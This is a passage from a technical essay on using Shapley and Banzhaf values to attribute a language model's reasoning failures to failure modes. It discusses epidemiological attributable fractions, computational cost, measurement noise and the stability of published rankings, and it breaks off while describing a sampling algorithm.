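For example, suppose 20% of the old problems are long, and the model fails on half of the long ones and a tenth of the short ones. Its failure rate on the old problems is 18%. If 60% of the new problems are long, each long problem gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each short one a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The analyst can then calculate the weighted failure rate, 34%, without testing the model on any new problems.

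The method needs overlap between the settings. Any value that a shifted variable can take in the new setting, given its causes, must also be possible in the old one. If the old setting had no long problems, no weighting could show how the model does on them.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the weights by training classifiers to tell old cases from new ones. The number of classifiers grows only linearly with the number of shifts, and because the weights multiply, the same test results give v(S) for every subset. But if each of five shifts triples the frequency of some rare condition, a case that meets all five conditions gets a weight of 3⁵ = 243, and a few such cases could largely determine the result. Zhang and colleagues report some variance in their estimates and suggest reducing it with better density estimation.

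The method was tested on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, with training data from the American Midwest and test data from the South. The researchers had deliberately left many older Midwestern patients out of the training data, so they knew age was part of the problem. The method attributed 29.5% of the added error to age. When the researchers added more older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This is encouraging because they checked the attribution by acting on it, though they did so for only one of the shifts.

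Zhang and colleagues used tabular data and images, not language-model reasoning. To apply the idea to failure modes, an analyst would label the modes in existing problems, then weight the problems so that every combination of modes has the same mix of topics, lengths and other relevant properties. This would require overlap, meaning that each kind of problem occurs with each combination of modes, so reweighting can't supply values for combinations that never occur and works badly for rare ones.

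### Average attributable fractions

Epidemiologists have long divided disease cases among overlapping risk factors. An attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without a given risk factor. In 1995, Eide and Gefeller proposed removing the factors one after another and recording how many more cases each removal prevents. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* recounts one of their examples, on chronic cough. Smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and occupational dust together for 51.2%, so dust is assigned 10.0% if it is removed after smoking.

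Since the result depends on the order, Eide and Gefeller also proposed averaging over all orders. In their 2016 paper, Ferguson and colleagues give a formula for this average that uses the same weights as the Shapley value. They applied it to a Norwegian study of 4,270 people, in which living in a town or the country accounted for 12.7% of chronic cough, smoking for 35.0%, and exposure to dust or gas at work for 12.5%. These add up to 60.2%, the fraction for all three together.

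The failure rate with a chosen set of modes present can be estimated from a statistical model, without running an experiment. In *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009) fit a logistic regression, which predicts each person's probability of disease from all the risk factors. They then mark everyone as unexposed to one factor and add up the new predicted probabilities. The observed number of cases minus this sum is the number of cases attributed to that factor.

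The data covered 2,217 Americans aged 40 or over, 279 of whom had cardiovascular disease. Being 60 or older accounted for 54% of cases when it was the first of seven factors to be removed, 13% when it was the last, and 31% on average over all removal orders. The averages for the seven factors added up to 90% of cases, while a common formula that treats each factor separately gave a total of 260%.

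For failure modes, the same procedure would start from ordinary test problems and predict how many failures would remain without each mode. The other modes would be present only in the problems where they already occur, whereas v(S) is the failure rate when every problem has all the modes in S. Attributable fractions therefore depend on how common each mode is.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Return to the flour example, and suppose that 10% of ordinary problems have a conditional rule (R) and 50% need a conversion (U), independently of each other:

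| | R | U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value from edited problems, points | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Share of the ordinary failure rate, points | 1.65 | 2.25 | 3.9 |
| Average attributable fraction, % of failures | 17 | 23 | 39 |

(The ordinary failure rate is 9.9%. It falls to 8% without R, 7.4% without U and 6% without either. The last row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.)

R does more harm where it occurs, but U causes more failures because it is five times as common. A developer who wants fewer wrong answers in ordinary use should probably start with U. The values from edited problems are better for predicting how the model will do on problems with many conditional rules.

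### When a share is a causal effect

When an analyst edits the problems, the difference between two failure rates measures the effect of the edit if both combinations of modes use the same original problems and the new reference answers are correct. It measures the effect of the failure mode only if the edit also changed nothing else that matters. The analyst can test this last condition with dummy edits and alternative wordings, which is a considerable advantage over observational methods.

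Reweighting relies more on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data. Zhang and colleagues assume that the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, is known and that the data include every variable in it. They also assume that the shifts are independent changes to parts of that graph. In one of their examples, a model predicts Y from X, and its performance changes by the same amount whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The change should be attributed entirely to a shift in X in one case and to a shift in Y in the other. It is generally impossible to tell from observational data which graph is right.

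Attributable fractions have the same weakness. Ferguson and colleagues (2020) object to Eide and Gefeller's original definition, which measures how far disease would fall if everyone had the risk of the least exposed group. That group may be healthier for unrelated reasons. People with heart disease visit doctors more often, so this definition could attribute the disease to the visits. Similarly, a model may write more working on harder problems. The definition would then attribute some failures to long working, even if shortening it fixed nothing.

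The remedy is to define the fraction by an intervention. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* compares the actual risk with the risk if someone set the exposure to a chosen baseline, written do(X = x₀). Estimating the risk under that intervention from observations requires data on the common causes of exposure and disease. For failure modes, these causes would include anything that both makes a mode more likely and makes the problem harder.

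Risk factors can also cause one another. A better diet may lower blood pressure, so removing a bad diet leaves less high blood pressure to remove. Likewise, a long problem statement may make the model more likely to overlook a constraint, so shortening the problem may also make that mistake less common. Ferguson and colleagues say that the usual calculations ignore these indirect effects. They compared stroke estimates from a causal graph that included the effects with estimates from one that did not. Physical inactivity accounted for 19.5% of strokes with the indirect effects and 16.5% without them. The total for all ten risk factors was 88.6% in both cases, so a reader could not tell from the total that one of the two graphs must be wrong.

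## Why exact computation doubles with each added mode

The flour problem had two modes and four versions. A third mode would require eight versions, because an editor would have to write each of the original four with and without the new mode. In general, K modes have 2^K subsets, including the empty one, so each new mode doubles the number of failure rates v(S) needed to calculate the Shapley values.

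### Fewer subsets than orders

The definition averages over K! orders, and K! grows faster than 2^K. Ten modes can arrive in 3,628,800 orders but form only 1,024 subsets. Each order passes through K + 1 subsets, from none of the modes to all of them, so the six orders in the earlier three-mode example look up a failure rate 24 times. The table has only eight entries because orders share subsets. For example, A, B, C and B, A, C both pass through {A, B} and use its failure rate of 60%.

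This sharing works only if each subset has a single failure rate. If adding a discount rule and then changing the units gives a different text from making the same edits in reverse order, the model might fail more often on one text than the other. With five modes, testing every order separately would require 326 sequences of edits instead of 32 subsets. Using one fixed text per subset for each problem keeps the number of cases at 32.

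Nearly all the computation goes into measuring v(S). Each mode has 2^(K−1) marginal contributions, so 20 modes have about 10.5 million in total. Once the table is full, an ordinary computer can calculate these in seconds.

### Why exact values require every subset

An analyst might hope to leave a few subsets out. To see why this fails, collect the terms of the Shapley formula by subset. Each v(S) appears exactly once in the formula for φ_i. If S contains i, v(S) is the failure rate after i has joined the others, and it has a plus sign. If S lacks i, v(S) is the failure rate before i joins, and it has a minus sign. The coefficient of v(S) in φ_i is therefore

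$$c_i(S)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(|S|-1)!\,(K-|S|)!}{K!} & \text{if } i\in S\\[2ex]-\dfrac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!} & \text{if } i\notin S\end{cases}$$

Factorials are never zero (0! is 1), so the coefficient is never zero. Suppose the analyst has measured every subset except one, T. Two models could have the same failure rates on all the measured subsets and differ by δ on T. Their values of φ_i would then differ by c_i(T) × δ, which isn't zero. The measurements are the same for both models, so no calculation based on them could give the right φ_i for both. This applies to every mode's share, including those of modes outside T.

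In the three-mode example, suppose nobody had measured the failure rate with only B and C present, which was 20%. This rate has a coefficient of −1/3 in A's share and 1/6 in each of B's and C's. If it were 50%, the shares would be 22 points for A, 16 for B and 12 for C, instead of 32, 11 and 7. If it were 100%, A would drop from first place to last, with about 5 points. The shares would add up to 50 in every case, because the coefficients of any subset other than the empty and full ones sum to zero, so a bad guess at the missing rate can't be detected from the total.

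The proof rules out exact values but not good estimates. With ten modes, the failure rate for a subset of five has a coefficient of only ±1/1,260 in each share. Since a failure rate is between 0% and 100%, not knowing one of these rates leaves each share uncertain by at most 0.08 percentage points. Sampling and regression methods can work because most subsets individually have so little effect on a share. But there are 252 subsets of five, and if all their failure rates were unknown, a share could be uncertain by as much as 20 percentage points.

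Four subsets have the largest coefficients in φ_i in absolute value, 1/K or −1/K: the empty set, the full set, i alone, and everything except i. The add-one and remove-one scores use these same four subsets.

### The cost in model runs

If an analyst tests n problems for each subset and runs the model r times on each problem, the total is

$$\text{model runs}=2^K\times n\times r$$

Yang tested stability on samples of 5 to 40 problems, so n = 20 is a reasonable middle figure. It is still small enough that one extra wrong answer changes v(S) by five percentage points when r = 1.

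Existing lists of failures give an idea of how large K might become. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, and its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes. ErrorAtlas has 17 categories. The table below uses n = 20 and r = 1, and its last column assumes a price of one cent per run.

| Modes, K | List of this size | Subsets | Model runs | Cost at 1 cent per run |
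|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yang | 32 | 640 | $6.40 |
| 10 | – | 1,024 | 20,480 | $205 |
| 14 | Cemri and colleagues | 16,384 | 327,680 | $3,277 |
| 17 | Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | 131,072 | 2,621,440 | $26,214 |
| 20 | – | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 | $209,715 |
| 30 | – | 1,073,741,824 | 21,474,836,480 | $215 million |

The rows for 14 and 17 modes show only the scale, because those lists weren't made for this purpose and cover far more than one problem cluster.

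Existing records are unlikely to fill such a table. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* describes a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated runs. Fourteen modes have 16,384 subsets, so even if 1,600 runs all showed different combinations, about nine-tenths of the table would be empty. Real runs would repeat the common combinations and leave even more of it empty.

Someone therefore has to write the missing problems, and that work grows at the same rate. Writing 20 problems in every version requires 620 edited texts for five modes and 20,460 for ten. Running the model several times on each problem doesn't require more texts. If a person spends one minute checking each text and its new reference answer, the checking takes about 10 hours for five modes and 341 hours, or more than eight working weeks, for ten.

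The edited problems also become more crowded as K grows, because an average subset contains half the modes. A typical problem would have five added conditions when K is 10, and eight or nine when K is 17. A shopping problem with 17 added conditions would hardly resemble anything in the original test set, and each condition gives the editor another chance to get the reference answer wrong.

Templates can greatly reduce the work of editing simple problems. A program could store the flour problem as a basic text with optional changes and a formula that calculates the answer for any combination of them. It could then produce every version with almost no extra work, and a person would only have to check the template. This wouldn't work for problems whose answers don't follow from a simple formula.

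### How many modes are affordable

Yang writes that exact attribution over all 2^K subsets limits the method to small K, and that larger sets would need efficient approximations. This is true in general, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be five. Ten modes cost 32 times as much as five, which may still be affordable if five cost little. At n = 20, analysing all six of Yang's problem clusters with ten modes would take 122,880 runs, or about $1,229 at the assumed price. Checking the edited problems could easily cost more.

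Testing whether the results are stable would also take many runs. Yang repeated the whole procedure three times at each of four sample sizes in each cluster. If every repeat tested every sampled problem in every version, this would take 43,200 runs with five modes and about 1.4 million with ten. A researcher could therefore have enough computing power to analyze ten modes once, but not enough to check whether a second analysis would agree.

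Other researchers set higher limits on exact calculation when each value of v takes less computing. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) divides the money lost by an automated payment agent among faults such as dropped or delayed messages. Sharma calculates the shares exactly for up to 12 faults and samples orders when there are more. The agents are deterministic programs, so one replay gives the exact loss for a given set of faults. Twelve faults therefore need 4,096 replays, whereas testing every subset of 12 failure modes on 20 problems would need 81,920 model runs. Episodes in Sharma's benchmark have 7.6 faults on average and never more than 12, so the shares can be calculated exactly for all of them.

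Sarpong and Commey put the limit higher still, saying exact evaluation is generally infeasible for more than 20 input features. In their setting, computing one value of v can take as little as a single call to a predictive model with some of its inputs replaced, though some definitions of v require averaging over many calls.

Formulas can take less computation than either. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* uses three component models, writes all eight values as formulas, and reports that the attribution typically adds only a few seconds of computation. But if eight values took three seconds, the same approach with 20 components would take about four and a half days.

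The largest feasible K thus depends only weakly on the compute needed for each test. Reducing that compute by a factor of a thousand allows only about ten more modes, because 2^10 is 1,024.

### Hard problems with no missing data

Computing a Shapley value can be hard even when every v(S) can be found without running the model. Suppose each mode adds a known load to a problem, measured in whole units, and the model fails exactly when the total load reaches a threshold q. Game theorists call this a weighted voting game, after parties that need a certain number of seats to pass a law. The loads and the threshold determine every v(S).

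A mode with a load of 1 changes the result only when it joins a subset whose total load is exactly q − 1. Its share is therefore positive if some combination of the other loads adds up to q − 1, and zero otherwise. Suppose the other loads are 4, 6 and 9. With a threshold of 16, the mode gets a twelfth of the rise, since 6 + 9 = 15. With a threshold of 15, it gets nothing, since no combination adds up to 14.

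Deciding whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The difficulty comes from large loads. When the loads are small whole numbers, a program can quickly calculate the exact shares by counting how many combinations have each size and total.

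Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, proved the stronger result that computing the Shapley value in weighted voting games is #P-complete. This is as hard as counting all the solutions to problems like subset-sum, which is probably harder than deciding whether one exists. Van den Broeck and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, showed that exactly computing the Shapley values that explain a model's predictions can be intractable even for logistic regression with independent input features.

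These hardness results concern games with a short, known description, where no information is missing but the calculation may take too long. The earlier proof showed that without v(T), even an infinitely fast computer can't determine the shares of an arbitrary v, and it needs no unproved assumption about computation. The hardness results matter less for failure modes, because nobody has a short formula for how a language model's failure rate depends on its failure modes. An analyst has to run tests instead, and would run out of money for them long before the arithmetic became a problem.

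Some short descriptions do make the calculation easy. Sarpong and Commey describe TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees in time proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that product is 230,400, whereas 30 features have over a billion subsets. TreeSHAP avoids checking every subset by reading the branches of the trees directly. A language model has no comparable branches that show which failure modes lead to a wrong answer.

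### When a few measurements are enough

An analyst who knows how the modes combine can also get exact shares from a small part of the table. Here are four such cases:

| How the modes combine | Share of mode i | Subsets to test | With K = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects simply add up | its add-one score | K + 1 | 18 |
| Any one member of a group T causes the whole rise | 1/\|T\| of the rise if i is in T, otherwise 0 | K + 1 | 18 |
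| All members of a group T are necessary for any rise | 1/\|T\| of the rise if i is in T, otherwise 0 | K + 1 | 18 |
| Modes interact only in pairs | its add-one score plus half of each interaction it takes part in | 1 + K + K(K − 1)/2 | 154 |

In the additive case, a mode makes the same marginal contribution to every subset, so averaging over orders changes nothing. The analyst only has to test the problems with no modes and then with each mode alone. For the 17 categories in ErrorAtlas, with n = 20, this would take 360 runs instead of 2.6 million. Sharma likewise notes that repairing one fault at a time gives the right shares whenever the losses are additive.

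Members of a group share the rise equally whether any one of them is enough to cause it or all are necessary, as in the earlier examples with two causes. The analyst can find the members by testing each mode alone if any one is enough, or by starting with every mode present and removing one at a time if all are necessary.

If modes interact only in pairs, each mode must be tested alone and with each of the others. In the three-mode example, ignoring larger interactions would have given A, B and C 36, 15 and 11 points. These add up to 62 instead of 50 because they leave out the three-way interaction of −12 points. Also testing all three modes together would have revealed the mistake.

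If the modes fall into separate blocks, with interactions inside each block but none between them, additivity lets the analyst compute the shares for each block separately. Ten modes in two blocks of five then require evaluating 63 subsets instead of 1,024, because each block has 32 subsets and both include the empty one.

These shortcuts all depend on an assumption about subsets that the analyst hasn't tested. Suppose three modes each raise the failure rate from 10% to 30% when present alone. If their effects add up, the rate with all three is 70%, and each mode is assigned 20 percentage points. If any one mode produces the full effect and the others add nothing to it, the rate stays at 30%, and each is assigned about 7 points. Measurements of single modes are the same in both cases.

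Testing the full set would settle that question, but it can miss interactions that cancel out. If A and B together add 12 points more than their separate effects, and A and C together add 12 points less, the full set has the failure rate that an additive model predicts. B's share is still 6 points above its add-one score, and C's is 6 points below. Removing one mode at a time from the full set would catch this case, but it requires testing K more subsets. For an arbitrary v, confirming that the effects add up requires the full table. In more than a quarter of Sharma's payment episodes with losses from faults, the effects did not add up.

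## What the attribution found on reasoning benchmarks, and how noisy it is

Yang needed none of these shortcuts, because five modes have only 32 subsets. The June 2026 version of *TRUE* reports Shapley values for five failure modes in each of its six problem clusters. The calculation is exact in that it uses every subset, but the failure rates are measured on small samples of problems, and their errors carry over into the Shapley values.

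### The published shares

Area Calculation, in the prealgebra cluster, gets the largest share, 0.37. Another mode from the MATH problems, Application of Formulas, gets 0.32. Unconditional Update gets 0.27 on the CRUXEval programs. The name presumably means that the model always updates a variable that the program updates only under some condition. In the logical puzzles, Overlooking Constraints gets 0.25 and Logical Consistency Errors gets 0.22. Elsewhere, three modes tie at 0.13.

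If Yang didn't rescale these values, 0.37 means that adding an area calculation raises the failure rate by 37 percentage points, averaged over all orders of adding the failure modes. That would be a large effect, but removing the area calculation leaves a different problem, so part of the 37 points may just reflect how easy the new problem is. Application of Formulas has the same weakness, since removing the formula from an algebra problem leaves little of the original problem. Unconditional Update looks less affected, because an editor can delete the condition "if x > 3" from a program without changing any other line.

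Yang doesn't publish the failure rates v(S) behind these shares, though there are only 32 per cluster and all six tables would fit on a page. Without them, a reader can't tell whether area calculations cause failures on their own or only together with other modes. The paper also omits the number of runs per subset and gives no intervals for φ, so a reader can't tell whether the gap between 0.25 and 0.22 is larger than chance would produce.

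### The February and June versions

Yang's first version, from February 2026, used easier mathematics problems, from the GSM8K benchmark, and no programs.

| | February | June |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | GSM8K, BBH | MATH, BBH, CRUXEval |
| Problem clusters | 4 | 6 |
| Largest share | 0.35 (Date Calculation Errors and Item Count Misjudgment, tied) | 0.37 (Area Calculation) |
| Leading modes in logical puzzles | Data Interpretation 0.29, Order of Objects 0.21 | Overlooking Constraints 0.25, Logical Consistency Errors 0.22 |

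The logical puzzles come from the same benchmark in both versions, but the leading modes have different names. Some of the difference may be wording, because the February version classifies Order of Objects as a constraint error, which sounds close to Overlooking Constraints. The two clusters may also contain different puzzles. Still, a developer would have started with data interpretation if they acted on the February list, and with constraints if they acted on the June list.

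In the February version, the model under test, GPT-4o-mini, solved between 75% and 91.7% of the problems in each cluster, which can leave few mistakes to analyze. At 91.7%, a sample of 40 problems contains three or four wrong answers on average, fewer than the five modes Yang takes from a cluster, and a sample of five has about a 65% chance of containing none. One wrong answer can suggest several modes, and Yang may have collected several answers to each problem, but a list of modes based on so few mistakes can easily change with the sample.

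### Stability of the lists and rankings

Yang's repeated trials, three each on samples of 5, 10, 20 and 40 problems, test for this with two measures.

One measure is the overlap between lists described earlier, usually called Jaccard similarity. Its lowest average in the June version is 0.59, which three comparisons would give if two pairs of lists shared four modes (0.67 each) and the third pair shared three (0.43). This is clearly better than chance. Two lists of five modes picked at random from ten candidates would typically share two or three, for a score of 0.25 or 0.43.

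Jaccard similarity also depends on how strictly the judge decides that two modes are the same. The February version has "Percentage Confusion" in one cluster and "Misinterpretation of Percentages" in another. If one trial produced the first label and another trial produced the second, a lenient judge would match them and a strict one wouldn't.

The other measure, Kendall's τ, compares the order in which two rankings place the same modes. For every pair of modes, the rankings either agree or disagree about which comes first. With C agreements, D disagreements and k modes,

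$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\tfrac{1}{2}k(k-1)}$$

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Five modes form ten pairs, so if two rankings agree on seven pairs and disagree on three, τ is 0.4. Ties lower the maximum. If three modes have equal shares in one ranking, the three pairs among them count as neither agreements nor disagreements, so τ can't exceed 0.7.

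Averaging Yang's June figures over the six clusters gives:

| Problems in the sample | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean τ | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Pairs in the same order, if there are no ties | 65% | 71% | 79% | 69% |

The ranking becomes more stable as samples grow to 20 problems, then less stable at 40. If the instability came only from small samples, τ should keep rising. Larger samples also share more problems, which should raise τ further. For example, two samples of 40 from a cluster of 60 would share about 27.

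The fall from 0.58 to 0.38 may be chance. The τ of two random rankings of five modes has a standard deviation of 0.41, so the standard error is 0.24 for an average over three trials and about 0.10 for an average over all 18. A difference of 0.20 between two 18-trial averages is therefore about 1.5 times its standard error. The rankings do carry some information, because even 0.30 is three standard errors above zero. But the figure for any single cluster is very imprecise, because it rests on only three trials.

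Yang's claim that the method identifies failure modes reliably is fair for the lists, which mostly keep three or four of their five modes, but not for the rankings. At 40 problems, two rankings disagree on the order of nearly a third of the pairs. The February version showed higher agreement, with a τ of 0.67 to 0.88 at 40 problems in the three clusters for which its text gives a figure. For rankings, the June results don't support the February conclusion that stability levels off at about 20 problems, so that large samples aren't needed.

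### How measurement noise reaches the shares

The failure modes, the edits and the measurements all vary from trial to trial, but the language model that labels the errors stays the same. Even with a fixed list of modes and perfect edits, the failure rates would contain sampling noise. The formula for φ shows how much of that noise reaches the shares.

Suppose the measured v(S) has the same standard error σ for every subset, and the errors are independent. Each share is a sum of the failure rates multiplied by their coefficients c_i(S). The variances of independent errors add up after each is multiplied by its squared coefficient, so

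$$\mathrm{SE}(\phi_i)=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{S\subseteq F}c_i(S)^2}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{s=0}^{K-1}\binom{K-1}{s}^{-1}}$$

For five modes, the inner sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/4 + 1, or about 2.67, so the standard error of φ is 0.46σ.

A ranking depends on differences between shares. Any subset that contains both modes, or neither, has the same coefficient in both shares and drops out of the difference. That leaves 16 of the 32 failure rates:

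$$\mathrm{SE}(\phi_i-\phi_j)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{(K-1)^2}\sum_{s=0}^{K-2}\binom{K-2}{s}^{-1}}$$

For five modes this is 0.58σ. When the failure rate is near one half, σ = √(0.25/n) for n problems. The last column below shows how often noise alone would reverse the order of two modes whose true shares are 0.25 and 0.22.

| Problems per subset | SE of v(S) | SE of φ | SE of a difference | Chance of the wrong order |
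|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.224 | 0.103 | 0.129 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.073 | 0.091 | 37% |
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.052 | 0.065 | 32% |
| 40 | 0.079 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 26% |

Even with 40 problems in every subset, the standard error of a difference is larger than the gap between Overlooking Constraints and Logical Consistency Errors, so about one repeat in four would put them in the wrong order. For a gap of 0.03 to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, each subset would need about 356 problems, or more than 11,000 model runs for the cluster. Area Calculation's share of 0.37 is ten times its standard error of 0.037, so it is far from zero, despite the doubts about what the edit changed.

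The noise is smaller when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 10%, the standard error of a difference is 0.027 with 40 problems in each subset. It is much larger if "40 problems" refers to the whole sample. Spreading 40 problems and one edited version of each evenly over the 32 subsets would give an average of 2.5 texts per subset and a standard error of about 0.18 for a difference. Yang doesn't give the number of runs per subset, so it's unclear which case applies.

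The Shapley value φ is less noisy than an add-one score. An add-one score is the difference between two failure rates, so its standard error is 1.41σ, three times that of φ. This is partly because φ uses more runs, but if the analyst divided the same number of runs among only the six subsets that the five add-one scores require, the standard error of each score would be 0.61σ, still above that of φ.

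### Testing the same problems in every version

These figures apply when each subset has its own set of problems. An analyst can instead write every problem in all 32 versions, as in the flour example. If a sample then happens to contain many hard problems, all 32 failure rates rise together. In the formula for φ, every failure rate with a plus sign is paired with one that has a minus sign and the same weight, so an equal rise in all 32 cancels out.

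How much this helps depends on where the noise comes from. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the variance of a model's score into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. Using the same questions on both sides of a comparison reduces data noise, and averaging several runs on each question reduces prediction noise.

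For example, suppose half the problems are easy, with a 20% chance of failure on each run, and half are hard, with an 80% chance. Suppose also that none of the edits has any effect. The overall failure rate is 50%, and a single answer to a randomly chosen problem has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is data noise and 0.16 is prediction noise. With 40 problems per subset, the standard error of a difference between two shares is then:

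| | One run per problem | Four runs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| New problems for each subset | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Same problems in every version | 0.037 | 0.018 |

Neither measure reduces the noise much on its own, but together they cut it by more than half. Wang finds the same pattern in comparisons between models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. When two models each solve about half the questions, the difference between them has to reach 11 percentage points to be statistically significant with neither measure, 8 points with either one, and between 2 and 4 points with both.

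On most of the benchmarks Wang examined, prediction noise was larger than the data noise left after pairing. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. This suggests that an analyst who already has all 32 versions of every problem should run the model several times on each version. However, Wang compares two models on identical questions, rather than one model on edited versions of a question. Pairing will help less if the edits change the problems' difficulty unpredictably.

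Some data noise remains because a mode may affect some problems more than others. If a mode adds 60 points to the failure rate on half the problems and nothing on the rest, its average effect is 30 points and the standard deviation between problems is also 30 points. With 40 problems, this variation alone gives the share a standard error of about 0.047. More runs on the same problems won't reduce this error. Measuring how much the shares vary when the test is repeated on the same 40 problems won't detect it either, because that variation comes only from prediction noise.

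Because Shapley values are additive, the share for the whole sample is the mean of the shares for its individual problems. An analyst can therefore measure both kinds of noise by computing φ separately for each of the 40 problems and dividing the standard deviation of the results by √40. If each problem was tested in every version, this requires no extra model runs, and Yang could have published an interval for every share.

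### Which axioms survive random answers

The axioms assume that each subset has one fixed value, but a language model that samples its answers can fail at a different rate each time it runs on the same problems. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) works out which axioms still hold in that case. The paper uses the Shapley value to attribute a model's output to parts of its prompt rather than to attribute failures to failure modes, but the same argument applies.

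Efficiency fails if the analyst retests a subset each time the formula uses it. In the flour example, v(R) has a weight of +1/2 in R's share and −1/2 in U's, so it cancels in the sum. Suppose the analyst measures the failure rate with R alone as 20% when calculating R's share and 24% when calculating U's. R still gets 19 points, but U gets 7 instead of 9, so the shares sum to 26 points although the failure rate rose by 28.

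Naudot and colleagues point out that averaging several runs per subset makes the shares less noisy but doesn't restore efficiency. This seems a minor problem, because the error in the shares' sum averages out to zero and shrinks with more runs. Measuring each subset once and reusing the result, which an analyst with a full table of v(S) does anyway, makes the sum exact, although the individual shares can still be wrong.

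According to *llmSHAP*, symmetry and the null player condition hold even with fresh tests, but the proofs concern measured values, so a mode is guaranteed a share of zero only if it never changes any measured failure rate. When answers are random, a harmless mode will almost always change some of the measured rates. In the earlier calculation with 40 problems per subset, its share has a standard error of 0.037, so about one harmless mode in three would get a share more than 0.037 from zero. The February version of *TRUE* gives Context Misinterpretation a share of 0.02, which noise could easily produce for a harmless mode.

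Naudot and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which GPT-4.1-mini named the most likely disease from a list of symptoms. The value of a subset of symptoms was the similarity between the model's answer to that subset and its answer to the full list. The version that reused results stayed closest to the version with fresh tests as the number of symptoms varied, while the remove-one score fluctuated more. The temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, was only 0.2, so the experiment is a weak test of how randomness affects the scores.

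### The Banzhaf value

Some ways of averaging marginal contributions are less sensitive to noise than the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value gives every subset of the other modes the same weight, as if a coin toss decided whether each of them was present:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{K-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

In the three-mode example, A adds 20 points alone, 40 on top of B, 32 on top of C and 40 on top of both, so its Banzhaf value is the average, 33. B gets 12 and C gets 8. The three values add up to 53 points instead of 50 because the Banzhaf value doesn't satisfy efficiency. It gives each mode a quarter of their three-way interaction of −12 points, so 3 of those points are never subtracted. The gaps between the modes, 21 and 4 points, are the same as with the Shapley value, which is always true with three modes but not necessarily with more.

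In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) recommend the Banzhaf value for ranking training examples when v is noisy. In their setting, v(S) is the accuracy of a neural network trained on the examples in S, which changes with the random seed. They valued CIFAR10 images five times with different seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.04 for the Shapley value, 0.86 for the Banzhaf value, and almost exactly zero for the remove-one score.

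They explain the difference with what they call a safety margin. Suppose one player's marginal contribution exceeds another's by at least d on average at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest change to the table of v(S) that could reverse the order of two such players, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Noise does the most damage when it falls on the subsets with the largest weights. Equal weights leave no such weak points, and Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any method that satisfies the Shapley axioms other than efficiency. Their formulas give these margins, in multiples of d:

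| Modes | Remove-one | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 17 | 1 | 10.9 | 181 |

The Banzhaf value's advantage over the Shapley value is large with many modes but small with five. With five modes and independent errors, the standard error of a difference between two Banzhaf values is 0.50σ, compared with 0.58σ for Shapley values. An analyst could reduce the Shapley standard error by the same amount by testing a third more problems. The margins for 10 and 17 modes also depend on testing every subset, which is rarely practical with 17.

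The safety margin is a worst-case guarantee, as Wang and Jia acknowledge, and ordinary randomness rarely produces the worst case. A stable ranking also isn't necessarily the most useful. When they tested how well each method finds mislabelled training data, the Banzhaf value did best overall, but on a set of fraud records it scored 0.47 and the Shapley value scored 0.65, where 1 is perfect.

*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) covers a related instability, in which rankings change with the measure of performance. On practically every dataset, the Banzhaf value gave more stable rankings than the Shapley value or a variant called Beta Shapley. On data about Titanic passengers, the different performance measures agreed best for medium-sized subsets, which the Banzhaf value emphasises. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same holds for failure modes. It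 could matter if, for instance, one analyst counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure and another doesn't.

Wang and Jia argue that efficiency isn't essential for finding bad training data, because only the ranking matters there. The same is true of choosing which failure mode to repair first. An analyst can compute both the Shapley and the Banzhaf values from the same 32 failure rates without further tests. If the two methods rank a pair of modes differently, the order depends on how the analyst weights the subsets.

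## Estimating the values from sampled orders

Testing every subset of 17 or 20 modes usually takes too much computation, but an analyst can estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of orders because the value is an average over all orders. Mann and Shapley did this in the early 1960s for voting power in the US electoral college. *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (Castro, Gómez and Tejada, 2009) presents a method for cooperative games in general. Software packages such as shapiq now include it. Nobody seems to have tried it on a large set of failure modes, so the computing requirements below are calculated rather than measured in experiments.

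### The algorithm

1. Draw an order of the K modes at random, with every order equally likely.
2. Start from v(none), add the modes one at a time in that order, and measure the failure rate after each addition.
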